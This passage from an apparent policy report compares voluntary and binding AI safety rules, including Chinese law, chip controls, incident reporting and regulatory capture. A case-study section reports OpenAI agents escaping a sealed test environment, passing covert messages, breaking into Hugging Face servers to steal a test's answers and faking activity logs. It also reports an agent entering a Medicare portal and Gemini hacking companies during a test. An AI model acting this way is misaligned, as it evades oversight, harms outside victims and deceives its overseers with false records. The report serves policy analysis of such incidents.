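The lag matters less for some dangers. If the main worry is that a leading company will lose control of its most advanced model, limiting the leading companies reduces that danger for as long as they are ahead.

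### What Chinese developers have promised

The table understates Chinese developers' commitments because it leaves out agreements made in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by the country's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up teams to manage risk, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

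In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, pointed out the overlap with the Seoul text. But the Chinese text lacks the Seoul text's strongest promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulated chatbots before the EU or any US state did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

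The accompanying technical requirements, first issued in 2024, are far more exact than anything in California's law or the EU code. They include these tests:

- On a sample of at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, which stops a company from passing by refusing everything.

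These are standards in the full sense, because someone else can check the result. The authorities use them to review services, and a company that fails can't easily launch. But most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination, false advertising and breaches of privacy. The 2024 document also tells companies to watch for models that help to make malware or biological weapons, or that copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for these risks. A second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and weapons more fully, but it is non-binding guidance.

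The Measures also exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore seem largely not to cover publishing model weights for people abroad, although this kind of release worries foreign governments most.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that Chinese regulation contributed more to the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek than the companies' own efforts did. They called it "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI to leave safety to the government. That criticism is fair for a company's superintelligence plans, but for ordinary safety testing, a law that requires developers to reach a pass mark may well achieve more than a voluntary framework that uses phrases like "may consider".

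### The case against rules written by the largest companies

Besides complaining about a supposed cartel, small and open-weight developers argue that the large companies' safeguards can hinder defence against cyberattacks. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, it tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their filters blocked the work. It switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model. Nvidia, Hugging Face, IBM, Cisco and others then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open security tools that defenders can run and control.

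Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes someone named Papadatos, who calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both arguments have merit, and the practical answer may be to give defenders like Hugging Face fast access to closed models with the filters off.

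Supporters of open models also argue that these models serve people whom the large companies have no reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. They could not have rented such products, and they did not need permission to use open models.

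Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000 or more, would probably end projects of that size. This is a good argument against applying frontier rules to everyone, but it hardly applies to Moonshot or DeepSeek. Training a cassava model takes far less computation than the 10^26 operations that California's law sets as its threshold.

The worry about who sets the thresholds is harder to answer. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models in particular will have little say in its standards. Giving those developers seats on the committee that writes the tests would be a simple remedy.

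Some supporters of open models have become less sure of their views on the risks. In October 2026 the researcher Nathan Lambert responded to a wave of serious vulnerabilities with an essay called *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He thought the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but he also saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

### Chips, cloud services and customers

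A developer that won't sign an agreement still needs computers to train its models. One proposal is to make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough of them to train a frontier model, keep records and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks must check for money laundering. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that these checks would be harder to apply to the use of models than to training, because cloud companies would have to monitor huge numbers of small requests, which would create privacy problems. The checks also wouldn't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

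Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial operation, but none would be adequate against a capable state determined to evade it.

Governments can intervene earlier by controlling the supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow its military and technological progress. A seller could instead offer chips on condition that the buyer follows a safety standard. That would give a Chinese developer a reason to comply, whereas a ban mostly encourages it to find other chips. But the offer would work only if the United States were willing to sell and both governments accepted the inspectors.

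Customers can impose conditions as well. Since 2014 the British government has required some of its suppliers to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate. A health service could similarly refuse to buy any AI product unless an outsider had tested the underlying model. If the model were open-weight, the company hosting it could pay for the test, so the developer wouldn't need to cooperate. Purchasing rules can make a hospital safer, but they don't restrict a criminal who downloads the same model for free.

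The EU can go further and make compliance a condition of selling in Europe. Its AI Act applies to foreign developers, and it spares open-source models some paperwork but doesn't exempt the most capable ones from the safety duties. These rules are hard to enforce, however. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights. The threat of losing market access therefore puts strong pressure on a company that sells a service in Europe but little on one that gives its model away.

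The American testing system may have a similar gap. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release did not cover open-source models.

### International agreement

Governments have more authority over developers than any industry body, but they have struggled to agree. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set out to define shared risk thresholds and failed. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI, but such a statement binds developers only if a government turns it into law.

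Britain is making the next attempt. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, this would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

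The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States, China, France and the EU, which together cover the home governments of every developer in the table. However, it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. The four subjects are so broad that there is a real danger of a text like the Dumfries House Principles, which everyone can support because it requires so little.

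A narrower agreement might do more. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though their governments agreed on little else about technology. In a similar deal on open weights, each country could promise to stop its developers from publishing any model that scores above a set level on an agreed test of how much it helps with biological weapons. Each side would soon know if the other had broken the agreement, because anyone can download a published model and test it, whereas secret training runs are very hard to detect. A published model can't be recalled, which is a reason to require the test before release.

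## Voluntary and binding rules compared

Companies, industry bodies and governments can all write safety rules for AI developers. Each is better at some parts of the job, depending partly on what the rule covers. A test of a model's hacking ability may need revising every few months, while the duty to tell people that a model has broken into their computers rarely needs to change.

### Speed and technical knowledge

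Self-regulation is usually faster. A company can rewrite its safety framework in a day, but the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, didn't enter into force until August 2024. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is still poorly suited to AI agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable over time.

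But voluntary rules can get weaker just as quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to soften or drop their pledges to pause. Laws can also allow for change. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so they don't need a new review for each change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the agency's regime as strong on accountability. The EU similarly puts the details of testing in a code of practice rather than in the Act itself. Co-regulation therefore seems best for test methods, and law for duties that a company shouldn't be able to drop when business is poor.

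Developers also know their own models best. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, accepts that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues think governments struggle to pay for enough experts of their own. But the UK's AISI has shown that a government can hire good testers, and companies can be badly wrong about their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about a cyberattack without realising that its own agents had carried it out.

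### Coverage, checking and penalties

A voluntary agreement can cover developers in several countries more easily than a law can. The Seoul commitments covered developers in six countries from the start, which no single legislature could have arranged. But companies could join without giving anything up, and several never published a framework. A law applies in fewer countries but also binds companies that would rather stay out. Meta refused to sign the EU's code but has the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed.

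Voluntary checks sometimes go further than the law requires. No AI safety law required OpenAI to cooperate with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which published unflattering details, including that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. However, a company that admits investigators after one accident can refuse them after the next, while the EU's AI Office can demand documents from an unwilling company.

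Neither kind of access is enough if a model behaves differently under test. Rost compared six arrangements, from software used in criminal sentencing to the frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and concluded that compulsory disclosure works against trade secrecy but not against a system that manipulates its own evaluation. Rost made all the ratings alone. The voluntary commitments also had the weakest design in the sample and covered some of the most capable models, so the study can't separate the effect of design from that of capability.

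The case for self-regulation relies on reputational damage as the penalty. Bad publicity works within days and doesn't need a court. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the Hugging Face breach without being ordered to. But developers suffer no such damage from incidents the public doesn't know about. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked. A law can require disclosure even if no journalist asks. The state laws can't do much more than that because their fines are too small, as the New York example showed.

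### Legitimacy and durability

Most of the people who would suffer in an AI disaster have no say in the rules that developers and industry bodies write. But they can vote for legislators, and courts can strike down unconstitutional laws. Companies influence laws too. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. An industry body that published its drafts and gave outsiders a vote could be more open than this kind of lawmaking, although citizens still couldn't remove its leaders.

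Voluntary promises are vulnerable to changes of leadership. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. Executive action by governments has the same weakness. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, but he leaves office in January 2027 and his successor could cancel the order. Repealing a law such as SB 53 would take a vote of the legislature.

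The 2023 White House commitments show that voluntary rules can be durable, since they outlasted both the administration that negotiated them and the executive order that followed. Laws can be delayed, as when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by more than a year. But the EU had to do this publicly, through a formal amendment, and companies had to obey the existing rules until then.

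### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, grew out of OpenAI's training and testing. OpenAI had put agents in a computer environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages, and later a way out. They then broke into Hugging Face, essentially to steal the answers to a hacking test. According to METR figures reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

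The Australian breach was smaller. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent read public and non-public files, but Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said they held only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)).

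Most of the dates below come from Sabin, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and texts the Australian government released in November.

| 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online without permission | |
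| 18 June | | An agent gets in (19 June in Australia) |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the test continue | |
| July | Agents break in | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack | |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| 12 August | | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date |
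| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR publishes its own | |
| 10 September | | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | | They confirm that the flaw is real |
| 23 September | | Prime minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | | OpenAI apologises |

The two disclosures differed greatly in speed. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of learning of its own part in it, although by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating. It is unclear when US authorities first learned of the attack, and the FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

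In the Medicare case, 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and another 29 before it told the Australian agency. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating to give a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. The government was also slow. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard, and Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

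### What OpenAI changed and what governments imposed

OpenAI made several changes voluntarily. Its technical report describes plans for tighter limits on what agents can access, more monitoring, including monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. The company paused some work on new models in August, and in late September it paused training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that it also promised an Australian task force.

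OpenAI paused training before the White House accord or any new law was in place. The pauses were costly, but they came after the harm, and OpenAI decided how long they lasted.

Governments mostly opened investigations:

- Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation. He has some extra leverage, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him in 2025 when it restructured. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, notes that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.
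- Newsom's September order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter AI bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
- Australia set up a taskforce to find out whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law was adequate. In November the government announced that it would legislate.

OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on the state's computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility just because its agents acted on their own. If they win, existing law may deter such accidents more than the AI laws do. As far as is publicly known, no authority had fined OpenAI or restricted its models over either breach by early December.

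### Would other rules have brought earlier disclosure?

The table shows what five sets of rules would have required if each had applied that summer. The last column counts from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded the Medicare breach. It assumes that the rules covered the breach, which is doubtful in every case.

| Rules | In force that summer? | Duty to report | Deadline for Medicare, if covered |
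|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, but voluntary | No specific duty | None |
| White House accord | No | None | None |
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably covers neither breach | 27 August, to California |
| RAISE Act | No | Probably covers neither breach | 15 August, to New York |
| EU Act with its code | Yes | Might cover Hugging Face | 17 August, to the European Commission |

The Seoul text covers assessing risks and publishing a framework, so OpenAI could accidentally break into a stranger's computers, tell nobody and still keep most of its promises. The accord is more relevant to preventing the breach, since its signatories promise controls to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An independent internal team might have stopped the test when the alarm sounded on 27 June. But the accord does not require a company to tell the victim.

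At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the most obvious law to apply. LawAI, a legal research institute, went through the law's four kinds of incident and ruled out three. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Faked activity logs look like deception, but the risk of catastrophe is harder to establish because the law's definition requires mass casualties or enormous damage. A lawyer could argue that agents able to do this to Hugging Face could do worse elsewhere, but OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed.

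SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the breach. Its list of incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it gave developers 72 hours to report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now says the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. New York's RAISE Act also gives developers 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is close to the one in SB 53.

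The EU's code is the most promising of the five because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one dies. But the Act's exemption for research could affect how the code applies to OpenAI's two breaches. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was going on sale that summer, whereas the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. The law would therefore be easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed promptly, than to the Medicare breach, which it disclosed late.

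None of these rules would have made OpenAI disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack much sooner, because it published a day after finding out. OpenAI failed to notice its role earlier, and a deadline that runs from discovery can even reward a company for not looking very hard. In the Medicare case, a deadline could have brought the report forward by up to 26 days, but the report would have gone to California, New York or EU officials, who had no duty to warn the Australian government.

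A better rule would require developers to notify a system's operator within 72 hours of discovering that their model has entered the system without permission. It would also require them to keep and review records of what their agents do online. The EU's data protection law already sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches to regulators. *Trust but Verify* also calls on California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

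### Do voluntary rules lead to law or delay it?

SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary rules can prepare the way for law. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. In July 2025, after a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended a "trust but verify" approach, Wiener expanded his bill to make disclosure compulsory for the largest companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the law's findings, major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. The requirement was easier to pass because legislators didn't have to invent the framework or guess whether companies could write one, but the law also inherited the existing frameworks' weaknesses.

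Online privacy in the United States shows how voluntary rules can delay binding ones. In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that a privacy law wasn't appropriate yet, because self-regulation was making progress. Its next survey found that only 20% of sampled commercial websites followed all four basic practices it checked for: notice, choice, access and security. In May 2000 the Commission voted 3–2 to ask for a law, but the following year a new chairman preferred to enforce existing rules. By May 2025 Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law.

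We can't know whether Congress would have acted in 1999 without the industry's promises. But the promises gave the Commission a reason to wait, and waiting mattered because the political opportunity didn't last. This fits experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in which voluntary programmes reduced people's support for strict regulation.

Voluntary rules can make a law both easier to write and less urgent to pass, so passing one depends on pressure from elsewhere. In California, that pressure came from a determined legislator and an expert report. Federal AI policy now looks closer to the privacy case, since Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Legislators introduced three stronger bills within about two months of the accord, but introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. An agreement that expired on a fixed date unless the companies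 had met measurable targets would give legislators less excuse to wait.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry more than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 and gives five companies $60 million each. Hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $1, but each company could afford a large team of lobbyists.

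Industry can influence regulators without money, because they depend on it for information and often for their next job. *Trust but Verify* is a mild example. Of the people who wrote or advised on it, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. This doesn't show that anyone's advice was biased, since people who understand both frontier AI and government are rare and have few places to work. But a regulator that drew all its staff from the companies would probably find it harder to imagine that the companies were wrong.

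Critics of self-regulation argue that industry rules are captured from the start. The Nasdaq dealers who largely ran their own regulator are a fair example. Critics of licensing worry instead that established companies will use strict rules to keep out competitors. Their best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly between US states. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to start a new scheduled airline and approved none.

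Some of these critics predict rules that are too weak, and others predict rules that are too strict for newcomers. Both problems can occur in the same system, for example if a licence is expensive to get but leaves its holder free to behave badly. It therefore helps to ask who would bear the cost of a particular rule. When OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that it wanted to keep out competitors. A duty to report break-ins would be a weak barrier, because it costs little and would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else, while a licence that required a year of expensive tests would be a much stronger one.

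### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

SB 53 is meant to combine the developers' knowledge with the state's authority. *Trust but Verify* explains it as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which a detailed law passed too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. The state therefore lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they do, and uses the resulting evidence to write better rules later.

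Companies can defeat this design by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", Fortune (2026) reported. Requiring a minimum set of tests and safeguards would reduce this problem, but it would again make the law difficult to keep up to date.

The design also fails if the government can't do its part. The FAA had long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. The FAA had far more staff and experience than any AI regulator has today. California would need people who can recognise what is missing from a developer's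 safety report.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious mixture in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
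3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that let their clients miss the target.

Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways of making AI safe. A private regulator could write its own testing software, and it might hold licences from several countries, so developers wouldn't have to follow a separate system in each. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Unlike under SAFA, a developer couldn't decline to take part.

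The greatest danger is that developers will shop for the most lenient regulator. If three regulators shared six developers equally, each would lose half its income when one client left. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking outcomes, which is feasible for common failures, such as agents deleting customers' files, but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the strict regulator and still about 90% under the lax one, so a clean record would hardly distinguish them. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

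Europe has used competing private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a licensed German certifier, had approved the company's quality system for years. It usually announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The EU later tightened its supervision of certifiers and required them to make unannounced visits.

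Assigning regulators to developers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. It would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on. As a compromise, the government could assign the regulators and give more work to those whose findings were confirmed when a second team repeated their tests. The regulators would still compete, but for the government's approval rather than the developers', so capture of the government would become the larger worry.
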